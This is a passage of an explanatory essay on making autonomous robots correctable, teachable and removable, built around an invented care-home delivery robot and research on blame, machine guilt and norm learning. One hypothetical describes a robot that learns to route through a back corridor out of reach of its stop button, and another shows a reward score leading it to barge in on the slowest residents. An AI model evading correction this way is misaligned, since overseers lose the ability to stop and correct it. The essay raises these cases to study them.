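# Designing autonomous robots to be correctable, teachable and removable by humans

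## What it means for a robot to be correctable, teachable and removable

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person directing each one. A hospital cart that finds its own way around an occupied bed meets this definition, but a welding arm that repeats one programmed path does not. People who live or work near autonomous robots need ways to object to what the robots do, to change it, and to remove any robot they can't change. Several fields have worked on this, largely separately. Moral philosophers have asked who is responsible when a robot causes harm, and psychologists and roboticists have asked how a robot could learn social rules. Computer scientists have studied why a machine pursuing a goal might try to avoid being switched off, and safety engineers have studied how to stop a heavy moving machine without hurting anyone.

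In an invented case, a care home leases a wheeled robot that carries meals, laundry and medicines to residents' rooms and opens the doors with an arm. It delivers promptly, but it enters without knocking, and one morning a resident who is getting dressed shouts at it to get out.

The robot is correctable if people can interrupt it and change what it does without it resisting. A carer who hears the shouting can stop it in the doorway and steer it back into the corridor, and it doesn't dodge her or start again when she turns away. It is teachable if instructions, criticism and demonstrations change its behaviour lastingly. After a resident complains that it came in without knocking, it knocks the next day at every resident's door, but not at the linen cupboard, where knocking isn't needed. It is removable if the people entitled to do so can stop it, restrict it or withdraw it from the place.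 The night nurse can switch it off, the manager can bar it from the top floor, and the home can return it to the supplier and still serve everyone breakfast.

### How the three come apart

A robot can have one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the care-home robot has a large red button on its back but cannot learn. Pressing the button halts the robot, but the next morning it goes into the same room in the same way, and the staff have to press the button again. This robot is correctable for a few minutes at a time, but it is not teachable.

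A robot can be teachable and still become harder to stop. Suppose engineers score a robot on completed deliveries and it keeps learning in the building where it works. Carers stop it mostly near the nurses' station, because that is where they stand, and a stopped trip earns no points. Over some weeks, its routes shift to the back corridor, where nobody can reach the stop button. The robot has learned from what the staff did and lastingly changed its behaviour, as a teachable machine does. It needs no wish to survive or dislike of being off to do this. It only has to learn which routes earn more points. It lacks what theorists call corrigibility, which means not resisting, evading or manipulating attempts to correct it or shut it down.

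A robot can be correctable and teachable but still hard to remove, because removability depends partly on the place where it works. Suppose a care home's robot stops on command and learns to knock, but the home has cut its evening shift because the robot carries the meals. Staff can still switch the robot off, but some residents would then get no supper.

### The parts of a learning robot

A policy is the rule by which a robot picks an action in each situation. Engineers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Programmers used to write such rules by hand. In a learning robot the rule is usually a neural network, a large web of numerical weights, and training sets the weights. One common method relies on a reward function, a numerical score that training pushes as high as possible over a whole run of actions. (Control engineers often prefer a cost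 function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

A robot can learn to barge in because of how its deliveries are scored. Suppose the engineers award 1 point for a delivery and subtract 0.005 for every second it takes. Going straight in takes 60 seconds and scores 0.7. Knocking and waiting adds 20 seconds, so it scores 0.6. Training therefore favours going straight in, though nobody at the supplier decided that it should. After the complaint, the engineers subtract 0.3 for each unannounced entry. Barging in now scores 0.4 and knocking scores higher, but only where residents answer promptly. Waiting more than a minute loses more than 0.3 points. A policy that can tell the rooms apart will therefore score best by going in unannounced on the slowest, and possibly frailest, residents in a care home.

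A robot can also learn from feedback, so engineers don't have to fix the whole score in advance. A carer might steer it through a proper visit by remote control, say which of two recorded visits was better, or intervene by taking over, redirecting or halting the robot while it acts. Software turns each of these into training data and uses the data to adjust the weights.

People cannot open a neural network and write in a missing rule. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) contrasts such networks with older expert systems, which store knowledge in readable symbols that a person can inspect and correct. A neural network has no such symbols, so people can find out what it has learned only by giving it test cases and watching how it responds. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, makes testing harder when it continues after delivery, because the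 system keeps changing. Matthias concluded that the designer of such a system has to permit errors, because the system can't improve without them.

Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and verbal instructions and outputs robot movements. Developers typically start with a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A carer can tell such a robot to knock before going in, and it may well do so, but it hasn't necessarily learned to knock in future. It won't retain the instruction for the next day's round unless some part of the system stores the sentence or changes the network's weights.

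A much simpler safety circuit surrounds the learned controller. It reads a few signals, such as the stop button, a bumper or a laser scanner, and brakes the motors or cuts their power regardless of the network's output. It doesn't learn, and it does little enough that engineers can test it thoroughly against published safety standards. The circuit lets a robot with an unreadable policy halt on command. It can also keep the arm from striking the resident, but it can't detect most of what people complain about, such as the robot's failure to account for her being half dressed.

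Some manufacturers want a safety layer that uses more information. In summer 2026 Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report from a robotics conference in Chicago, where Nvidia announced a system for humanoid robots that interprets sensor data about hazards and decides whether the robot should stop or can continue. Amit Goel of Nvidia described a "safety brain" and a "functional brain" that have to exchange information often. Such a layer should cause fewer needless halts, but it loses some of the simplicity that made the plain circuit easy to trust.

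### Where the demand comes from

Matthias was more concerned with blame than with repair. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had control. A maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which states what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that discovers that galloping saves battery, gallops round the flat and injures a small child. The maker didn't program the gallop, and the parents couldn't have foreseen it. He used the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to be fairly held responsible for.

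Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered who could be held responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer gave the order, but if the machine selects its own targets, the order didn't determine what it would do. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't bear full responsibility for their actions. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he argued that using these weapons would be unethical.

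The argument is weaker for a robot carrying a lunch tray than for that aircraft. Sparrow granted that a weapon that is merely unpredictable resembles long-range artillery, and whoever fires it accepts the risk. By the same reasoning, the manager who leases the robot accepts the risk of rude entries. The difficulty of assigning blame also predates learning machines. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012).

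Still, the gap explains rather well why correction matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most accounts of responsibility share three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. On the morning of the first complaint, perhaps nobody in the care home met them. If somebody who knows about the problem by the afternoon can change the robot or remove it, and does neither, that person is responsible for the second intrusion. A robot that people can correct and remove therefore narrows the gap from the second incident onwards, but not for the first.

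The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further and proposed treating the machine itself as accountable, much as people treat a dog, without calling it responsible. People would then modify or delete an artificial agent that behaved badly. Deborah Johnson has argued against attributing moral agency to computers at all, because it turns attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Her worry has some force in a care home, where a supplier could retrain the robot as a cheap way to close a complaint. Matthias's premise that society cannot do without learning machines is also doubtful. He based it on traffic control and similar tasks that simpler programs cannot handle, but a care home can do without a delivery robot on the day it arrives. The home can come to need the robot later if it reorganises its work around the machine.

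The other source of the demand is the need for robots to follow human norms, which has little to do with blame. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, proposed that any robot that collaborates with people, looks after them or helps them must have moral competence, beginning with a system of norms and the language to communicate about them. A norm is a rule about what one may, must or must not do in a context, which a community expects its members to follow. Bertram Malle, a psychologist, explained the reasons more fully in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). Norms tell people what to do, let them predict one another and settle who does what. Human behaviour varies too much for programmers to prepare every response, so a robot among people has to learn their norms, partly by watching what they usually do and partly by being shown or told. Malle,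 Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, described the requirement as a capacity to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. The philosopher Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, made responsiveness to blame a design requirement too.

Malle expected the task to be manageable because each robot has a limited role. An elder-care robot must know how to behave in a senior home but not in a kindergarten. This narrows the problem, but even in one building, a robot that learns from what people usually do can learn the wrong thing. If hurried carers often skip knocking on the morning round, a robot that copies them will skip it too. Until someone objects, the robot will have no way to learn that the norm is to knock.

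### Where such robots work in 2026

Few of the robots working in factories are autonomous. The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, with more than 600,000 new units. China took 59 per cent of the new machines, while installations in the European Union fell by 11 per cent, as Popa reported in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026). The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). Traditional welding and palletising robots follow fixed rules and give the same result each time. If one of them does something unwanted, a technician edits its program.

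The number of humanoids is a better guide to how common learning robots are, and it is small. Buyers took only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, the first year the federation tracked them, according to DCNews' summary, *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. Many of those machines generated training data instead of doing jobs, which fits the need of vision-language-action models for recorded movement. Carmakers that are testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten. Bank of America nevertheless forecasts 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, a very steep rise from 7,000 even if the bank counts machines that the federation leaves out.

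Mint reported that humanoids were only starting to enter factories and warehouses in summer 2026, and that those made by the American company Agility worked inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Cobot was developing wheeled robots with arms that can push hospital carts at walking speed, which are similar to the care-home machine. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. Homes have had robot vacuum cleaners for two decades, but humanoids for the home are still mostly at the planning stage. Humanoids have had some mishaps near the public. One danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no serious injury or death, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they have an interest in their robots appearing safe and few humanoids work outside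 cages yet.

### The path of one correction

When the resident in the care home shouts "Get out," the robot's software must first notice the objection and recognize that it concerns the robot and not the television. Understanding the objection is harder. The fault could be the missing knock, the early hour or the arm on the door handle, and choosing among these takes some grasp of how people treat a private room. The robot must then learn from the correction, which means changing its policy so that it knocks at every resident's door tomorrow without getting worse at other tasks, such as carrying soup.

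Acceptance requires the correction to come from somebody entitled to give it. A resident surely has a say over her own room, though a passing visitor may not. The robot must also not work around the correction, as the one in the back corridor did. If learning is slow or fails, enforcement has to come from outside the policy. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the robot and steps in when it is about to break a stated rule. It can hold the robot at the threshold until somebody answers. If that fails, the manager can take the robot off the floor.

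Checking is the last step, and it is easy to skip because the complaints have stopped by then. Someone has to test whether the robot knocks at three in the morning as well as at noon, and whether it still knocks after the next software update. If the robot knocked only when a carer was in the corridor, every carer would think the correction had worked.

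## How a robot can take in moral criticism

Moral criticism means telling an agent that what it did was wrong, by blame, reprimand or objection. When the resident shouts at the delivery robot, she is criticising it and also showing that somebody minds what it did, which the engineers didn't know when they scored its deliveries. Zac Cogley argued in The Gradient that a robot wouldn't be much use among people if it ignored such remarks and left its makers to learn from them.

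### The Design Argument

Cogley's Design Argument, which takes its outline from Malle, starts from Malle's point that fixed rules fail when a machine has to deal with people. Even a supermarket's self-checkout machines need an employee nearby to handle whatever the programmers didn't expect. The next premise is that people learn much of how to act in new situations from moral criticism and the threat of rejection that comes with it. A robot that does well among people must therefore be able to interpret blame and respond to it properly. Cogley adds that a robot that never erred would have no use for criticism, but all robots will sometimes err, so each needs a way to change when an error is discovered.

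The argument depends most on the premise about criticism. Malle (2014) offers some support for it in a theory that describes blame as a moral judgment that is both cognitive and social, regulates behaviour and requires warrant. If people need grounds for blame, their blame usually identifies something specific, such as an act or a neglected duty, which is much more information than a bumper signal provides. The care-home robot has no sensor that measures whether a half-dressed woman objects to its company, but it learns this from her shout.

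Still, the conclusion goes a little further than the premises allow. It follows from them that criticism has to reach whoever or whatever revises the robot, but not that the robot has to interpret it. The resident could complain to a carer, who tells the manager, who writes to the supplier, who sends an update three weeks later. That is tolerable if complaints are rare and similar, but it works badly if forty residents want forty slightly different things, or if a resident with dementia can shout but can't fill in a form. The argument is therefore stronger when the setting is more varied and a mistake will recur sooner, because the robot then has to do more of the interpreting on the spot.

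Cogley also argues that engineers could build such a machine. A network that learns chess becomes sensitive to the safety of the king without anyone programming that rule. Noah Goodall has proposed training a network for self-driving cars in a similar way, using recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses while people score the possible actions as more or less morally correct. Cogley grants that robots responsive to blame are a long way off, and like Malle he expects each to handle only one kind of setting.

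### Machine guilt

Cogley calls the mechanism that turns blame into change "machine guilt". Guilt in people is partly a way of correcting errors. Blame from others prompts it, and it leads the guilty person to revise how they see the situation in which they chose badly. Machine guilt does the same job in a robot that can represent that it did the wrong thing within its area of work and how serious the wrong was. These representations cause the robot to revise how it rates the actions open to it. The definition requires neither pain nor consciousness, and Cogley leaves open whether existing learning methods could supply the mechanism.

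After the first complaint in the care home, the engineers manually set a penalty of 0.3 points for each unannounced entry. A robot with machine guilt would set such a penalty itself. It would record that it had entered an occupied bedroom without knocking and that this was wrong, attach a weight to the record, and rate entering that way lower from then on.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, proposed something more ambitious, a robot whose guilt and shame grow out of its own body. Internal variables and simulated hormones would make some events good or bad for the robot itself. Its emotional state would consist of four quantities, and their balance would give an overall value:

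$$V = \text{hope} + \text{relief} - \text{fear} - \text{frustration}$$

Shame would be the expectation of contempt or ridicule, the social counterpart of fear, and pride would be the social counterpart of hope. Such a robot could also learn by watching. If it saw one person hit another and heard the victim cry out, it could learn that hitting is bad without anyone scolding it.

A robot that relied mainly on shame would have a serious weakness in a care home. If it learns to predict and avoid scolding, it has no reason not to barge in on a resident who can't speak or is afraid to. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, finds the same weakness in people, who can learn to avoid being blamed without ever considering why what they did was wrong. Balkenius and colleagues ask for more than shame, including an understanding of causes and of other people's goals. But Cogley's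 simpler mechanism has the advantage of recording the wrong itself, so the robot can apply what it learns from a talkative resident to a silent one.

### From a shout to a changed habit

*When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) divides moral competence into five components: norms, a vocabulary for them, moral cognition and affect (noticing violations and judging whoever committed them), decisions that respect the norms, and communication about them with others. An agent can have some of these without the rest. Young children notice many violations but often fail to build the rules into their own plans. A robot could identify every rude entrance in a video and still keep entering rudely itself.

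A robot uses all five components to take in a single piece of criticism. If the resident shouts "You can't just walk in here!", the software has to recognise the words as criticism, find the action they refer to, infer the norm, grade how serious the breach was, update what the robot will do and acknowledge the person.

Taken literally, her sentence is false, because the robot has just done what she says it can't do. Software that interpreted "can't" as a report of inability might treat the remark as information about a physical obstacle, such as a locked door or a broken lift. Malle and Scheutz suggested building a moral vocabulary from keywords sorted into three groups, covering norms and personal qualities, violations and violators, and responses such as blaming or forgiving. Her sentence contains no obvious word from these groups, so a simple keyword search would probably miss the objection.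 A good language model would probably recognise it, but would still need to establish that she was addressing the robot and not a visitor who had come in behind it.

In the ten seconds before the shout, the robot opened the door, rolled across the carpet and raised its arm to set down a tray. From "walk in", the software can infer that the resident objected to the robot entering, provided it understands that the phrase can apply to a robot on wheels. "How dare you!" alone would have been far less help. Timing narrows the search when someone objects at once, but if the resident waits until lunch and tells a carer that the robot was horrible this morning, the software has hours of records to go through. If it wrongly concludes that the arm movement was the problem, the robot will change that movement and still come in unannounced tomorrow.

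Several norms would fit the criticism even if the software identified the right action. The resident might want the robot never to come in, or to stay out while she is dressing, before eight, or until it has knocked and she has answered. "Just" is the best clue, since it suggests that she objects to the lack of some preliminary, not to the visit itself. "Here" could mean her room, every bedroom or the whole building. According to Malle and Scheutz, people settle such questions using many cues, including the physical space, the time of day, and the roles, relationships and goals of those present. The robot would stop bringing her breakfast if it chose the broadest norm, and would knock at her door but not her neighbour's if it chose the narrowest.

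People who judge a wrongdoer also weigh what the person caused, what they intended and what they could have done differently. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75 per cent of people judge that she did it intentionally, but adding that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room suggests she didn't. A robot that is blamed has to check its own record for some of the same things. Suppose it entered a resident's room without knocking because a carer had told it, "Go straight in, she's expecting you." The resident would still have reason to object, but the robot would need to learn something about relying on carers as well as about knocking. The most important thing for it to work out is what it could have done differently, because that is what it should do next time.

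To grade severity, software could draw on research into how people criticise one another. *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism* (Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle, 2014) reports that people largely agreed when they judged 28 English verbs of moral criticism on 10 features. The work later grew to 32 verbs and about a dozen features, which Brown University's *Moral Psychology* page sorts into three dimensions: how intense the criticism is, whether it goes to the offender or to other people, and how much power and influence it indicates. The resident's shout at the robot is intense but carries little institutional power. A manager's letter to the supplier may carry a great deal of power, even though it is polite and isn't addressed to the robot.

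The map describes acts of criticism, but a robot also has to assess how bad the offence was. One resident, who is hard of hearing, might shout about cold tea while another murmurs that the robot's arm pressed on his chest. Software that judged severity by the intensity of the complaint would deal with the tea first. The robot needs its own estimate of the harm, and norms that rank an arm on somebody's chest well above cold tea.

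Changing the robot's later behaviour is a separate learning problem, and interpreting the resident's criticism is useless if the software stores it somewhere the policy doesn't use. An acknowledgement that states the planned change lets her correct the robot's understanding. If it replies, "I'm sorry, I'll knock and wait for an answer from now on," she can tell it that knocking is fine but that it mustn't come before eight. A bare apology gives her nothing to check, and a fluent one from a language module with no connection to the policy would be worse, because she would think the matter settled until the next morning.

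Small error rates add up over these six steps. If the software got each step right nine times in ten, and the mistakes were independent, only about 53 per cent of objections would get through intact ($0.9^6 \approx 0.53$). Having the robot say the inferred rule aloud is an easy way to catch some of the mistakes.

### A guilt variable in working software

Roboticists at Georgia Tech built a crude form of machine guilt well before most of this language processing was practical. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes an "ethical adaptor" for armed military robots. The adaptor keeps a single number, called guilt, which rises when operators or friendly troops criticise the robot's conduct or when the robot finds that it did more damage than predicted. The number never falls during a mission. As it passes successive thresholds, the software switches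 off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive class, and at a set maximum it switches off all of them.

The amount of guilt that robot $i$ gains in situation $j$ comes from a formula that they adapted from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

$$\text{Guilt}_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i), \qquad \beta_j = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_{jk} + \tau$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the power of the situation to induce guilt. It is the sum of four kinds of harm $\beta_{jk}$, each weighted by $\sigma_k$, plus a term $\tau$ from operator input. The designers set the threshold $\theta_i$ for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor $a_j$, between 0 and 1, reduces the guilt when the mission is important.

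In one simulated mission, an unmanned rotorcraft bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then report two dead noncombatants, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Each death adds 1 point, the deaths together add 50 more because they exceed what the target justified, and the excess damage to the building adds 25. For a mission of medium importance $a_j$ is 0.75, so the guilt, leaving out $\theta_i$ and $\tau$, is $0.75 \times (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75$. This disables the guided bombs. The robot then attacks its next target with missiles, killing more noncombatants, and guilt reaches its maximum of 100. After that, the robot can only do work such as reconnaissance until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission after the robot returns.

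Arkin and colleagues stressed that the numbers were arbitrary placeholders, which matters because two deaths in themselves contribute 2 points and a damaged building 25. They had tested the adaptor only in simulation. They also planned for the review after a mission to produce new prohibitions for the robot, but they hadn't implemented that part. The adaptor therefore covers the third part of Cogley's machine guilt only by taking options away, and doesn't teach the robot a better way to act.

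They believed that the design would carry over to homes and healthcare. In the care home, each complaint about an unannounced entry might add 10 points, with bedrooms becoming off limits at 40 points and all travel at 100. After the fourth complaint, the robot would leave its trays in the corridor. The software would barely need to understand the complaints, because even if it misread every word, the robot would err towards doing less. But the robot would never have learned to knock. Doing less is a safer default for a rotorcraft, which can't bomb civilians without working bombs, than for a delivery robot, which may be holding a resident's heart tablets when it parks. A scaling factor like $a_j$ would also make the robot least responsive to complaints during the breakfast rush, when deliveries are most needed and residents are getting dressed.

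### Whether people hold robots to account

These designs are useful only if people actually criticise robots. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (2012). Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot, which introduced itself, showed them round the room and chatted with them about what they saw. Each student then played a scavenger hunt, with Robovie as judge and a $20 prize for finding seven items. The experimenters had made the game easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie insisted that each student had found only five items and withheld the prize.

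Many of the students became visibly annoyed and argued with the robot, Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held Robovie at least partly to blame. The students placed it somewhere between a vending machine, which none of them held accountable for a comparable failure, and a human being, whom most held fully accountable, as Cogley reports in The Gradient.

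The study is small, and losing $20 is a minor harm. Human operators also controlled Robovie from another room, as Time reported, though 71 per cent of the students believed it was acting on its own. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a robot itself could respond to blame. It does suggest that people will object directly, in ordinary speech, to a robot that talks and appears to make its own judgments, even after just 15 minutes with it. A delivery robot that never speaks may receive fewer such objections.

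The philosopher Markus Kneer notes that more recent studies also suggest people blame robots and AI systems in certain contexts. He finds this disconcerting because people who blame a machine may put less blame on its owners, users or designers. People may blame robots because they are willing to attribute a guilty state of mind to them, such as knowingly running a risk. John Danaher, whose argument Cogley discusses, had nearly the opposite fear. He predicted that people wouldn't think robots deserve punishment and might then unfairly punish a programmer or manufacturer. The Robovie results count somewhat against Danaher's prediction, though blaming a robot over a lost prize is very different from wanting to punish it for a death. Both fears can come true in different accidents.

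### Whether blaming a robot makes sense

People may be confused when they blame robots. Sparrow objected to punishing a machine that can't suffer, and he set a demanding standard for suffering. A machine meets it only if the people who punished it would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, extends the objection from punishment to responsibility as a whole. Her zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like moral people but feel nothing. If you tell one that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, it will step off, but Véliz doubts that your pain is its reason for moving, since it has never felt any. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. She argues that a being that feels nothing can't value anything,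 so it can't act for moral reasons or answer for what it does, and locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging".

Cogley replies that whether someone deserves blame depends on what blame is for. Two of its functions are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault. Blame can serve both functions for a robot that can act wrongly, register that it did, and tell people how it is changing. Suffering may matter in human punishment because people need the pain of guilt to improve, but a robot that improves without pain doesn't need to suffer. Cogley concedes that whatever people do to an unfeeling machine isn't punishment in the strict sense.

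His reply depends on a list of functions that a machine happens to be able to fulfill. Coleen Macnamara, whom Gogoshin cites, holds that accepting blame means feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. By that standard, Cogley's robot can at most make amends. Amends may be enough for the resident, who mainly wants privacy, but probably not for the family of someone the robot has injured.

Gogoshin defends robot responsibility differently, by asking what people actually require of each other. Nobody can observe another person's reasons, so praise and blame mostly respond to behaviour. If the practice demands only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms, then a robot with that capacity is morally responsible, and a stricter test would exclude many human beings. This seems to understate what ordinary blame responds to. In the T-shirt example, blame depends on what Sharon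 intended, even though onlookers can only infer it. The argument also assumes a robot that reliably follows moral norms, and Gogoshin leaves it to others to settle whether anyone can build one.

Gogoshin accepts that blaming a robot can leave a "blame vacuum", because the robot can't feel the sting of condemnation and nobody can meaningfully forgive it. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would answer to injured people on behalf of robots and humans who can't do so themselves.

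Daniel Tigard, whose view Gogoshin summarises, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, each of which depends on a different feature of the agent. Attributability depends on character, answerability on evaluative judgments, and accountability on regard for others. A machine may qualify for one kind but not the others. The delivery robot might be answerable in a thin sense if it could report that it had ranked speed above privacy, but it would still have no regard for the woman in the room. These distinctions fit the care-home case better than a plain yes or no about whether the robot is responsible, though it is generous to call a stored ranking a judgment.

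The design doesn't depend on who wins this dispute. The three parts of machine guilt would work just as well in a robot that felt nothing and deserved nothing, and that robot would still knock for the resident. Cogley himself asks why engineers should build a robot that changes its behaviour only after punishment when they could build one that changes it as soon as people say it did wrong.

Two of Véliz's points do matter to the design, however, and the first concerns proxies. She points out that a program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Engineers can write in an exception for vaccines, but not for every case they haven't encountered. A robot that learns from criticism can easily adopt a similar proxy, the absence of complaints. A resident who needs an antibiotic at six in the morning may object strongly when the robot wakes her, but the robot should probably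 still wake her the next morning.

Véliz worries more, as does Deborah Johnson, that attributing moral agency to machines lets the people behind them escape responsibility. A robot that apologises well could have this effect even if nobody believes it is responsible. The care home can guard against this by having the robot send each complaint to a named person, along with what it did and the rule it has inferred. If the robot intruded again, that person couldn't claim not to have known.

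## How a robot can represent and learn a community's norms

A robot that has worked out what a resident meant by her shout needs to store the rule in a form its planning software can use. The sentence "knock before entering" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which doors the rule covers, how much the rule matters compared with serving soup hot, or whether anyone else in the building follows it.

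### What the robot has to store

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, count a rule as a community's norm only if enough people demand it of each other and enough of them actually follow it. They write a norm as five parts:

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

$S$ is the community, $C$ the context and $A$ the action. $D_f$ combines the norm's type and force on a scale from −1 (the strictest prohibition) through 0 (merely permitted) to +1 (the strictest duty). $P$ is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually obeys the norm.

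Norms differ from shared habits in their force, because people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that everyone queue for the coffee. Norms are also tied to a context, unlike values such as honesty, which people can honour through many different actions.

With invented numbers, the care home's knocking norm and its exception for emergencies might look like this:

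| Part | Ordinary visit | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Community $S$ | Residents and staff | Residents and staff |
| Context $C$ | Closed door of a resident's room | The same door, with an alarm or a call for help inside |
| Action $A$ | Knock and wait for an answer | Open the door at once and call a carer |
| Force $D_f$ | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| Prevalence $P$ | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The exception is another norm with a narrower context. Malle and colleagues apply this approach to a nurse's assistant robot, which should be quiet in a patient's room but should announce itself if it is there to deliver medication. Both rules stay in the store, and the robot has to recognise which context it is in. The linen cupboard needs no entry, because the robot treats an action as irrelevant in any context where the action has no entry.

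Force and prevalence need separate numbers because one can change without the other. If hurried carers skip the knock three times in ten, prevalence falls to 0.7, but the residents mind a missed knock just as much. A robot that combined the two numbers would treat knocking as fairly optional.

The definition requires enough people to comply, though, so if almost no carer knocked, knocking would not count as a norm of the home, however strongly the residents demanded it. A home that applied the definition mechanically would then leave out the rule its residents care about most.

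### Asking the community

One way to fill a robot's store of norms is to ask people before the robot arrives and then let them correct it. Malle and colleagues set out four stages, beginning with a search for the norms of each place where the robot will work. They tested their search method on 80 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw four pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a restaurant, and had 60 seconds per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here".

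People produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, and fewer prohibitions than duties. Among the ten most common duties and ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes, 70 of the 80 duties and 37 of the 80 prohibitions appeared in only one scene. In a follow-up, 100 people saw a scene and judged listed actions one by one. They recognised the scene's own duties almost unanimously and rejected about half of the duties borrowed from other scenes. They were slower and less consistent when judging prohibitions.

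These results count against giving every robot the same general set of norms, since duties rarely carry over from one place to another. They also suggest that free recall is a poor way to find prohibitions. Few residents would think to type "don't come in while I'm dressing" before it had happened to them. Online workers looking at a photograph also aren't members of any particular care home's community. Malle and colleagues would therefore also use training materials, manuals and interviews. They call the result a Starting Norm Base and expect it to be incomplete.

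In the next stage, software without a body uses the norm base to plan tasks. It then plays what Malle and colleagues call a Norm Learning Game with people from the community. For example, a teacher tells the program that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones's medication to her room. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them.

The program may have mistaken the context, and the teacher then names the right one. It may have missed a norm, such as asking the chief physician before picking up pain medication, and the teacher adds it. It may also have given a norm the wrong force. If it plans to go in because the door is open, the teacher can say that announcing its presence matters more, and the program raises the force of announcing while keeping both actions in its store. The last stage repeats the cycle with photographs, video, virtual reality and free-form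 speech, and a physical robot enters the building only after that.

Mistakes in the game don't violate anyone's privacy, which makes it especially useful for teaching prohibitions. A robot can hardly learn these by watching a well-behaved community, because it never sees anyone break them. The software can also compare different teachers' answers and prompt them about contradictions. But people who judge a typed plan may miss things they would notice with a robot in the doorway, such as a knock loud enough to wake the neighbours. In 2020, Malle and colleagues described a full test of the method as "yet to come".

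### Learning from people who disagree

Residents and carers will give conflicting answers, and a robot should give three answers less weight than three hundred. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach an interval $[\alpha, \beta]$ to each norm, using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining uncertain evidence that distinguishes ignorance from doubt. $\alpha$ is how far the evidence supports the norm, and $\beta$ is how far the evidence leaves it possible. A robot with no evidence about a norm starts at $[0, 1]$. An interval of $[0.9, 1]$ for the duty to be quiet in a library means strong support, while $[0.3, 0.6]$ for a ban on talking there means mixed and rather limited evidence.

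Each new answer moves both ends. In a simplified form, with $x = 1$ for yes and $x = 0$ for no, the rule is

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\alpha_{\text{old}} + p_2\,x, \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = p_1\,\beta_{\text{old}} + p_2\,x, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = 1.$$

Suppose the robot asks five residents whether it may enter a bedroom without waiting for the occupant to answer. It gives weight $p_1 = 0.8$ to what it already believes and $p_2 = 0.2$ to each reply.

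| Reply | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | [0, 1] |
| No | [0, 0.80] |
| No | [0, 0.64] |
| Yes | [0.20, 0.71] |
| No | [0.16, 0.57] |
| No | [0.13, 0.46] |

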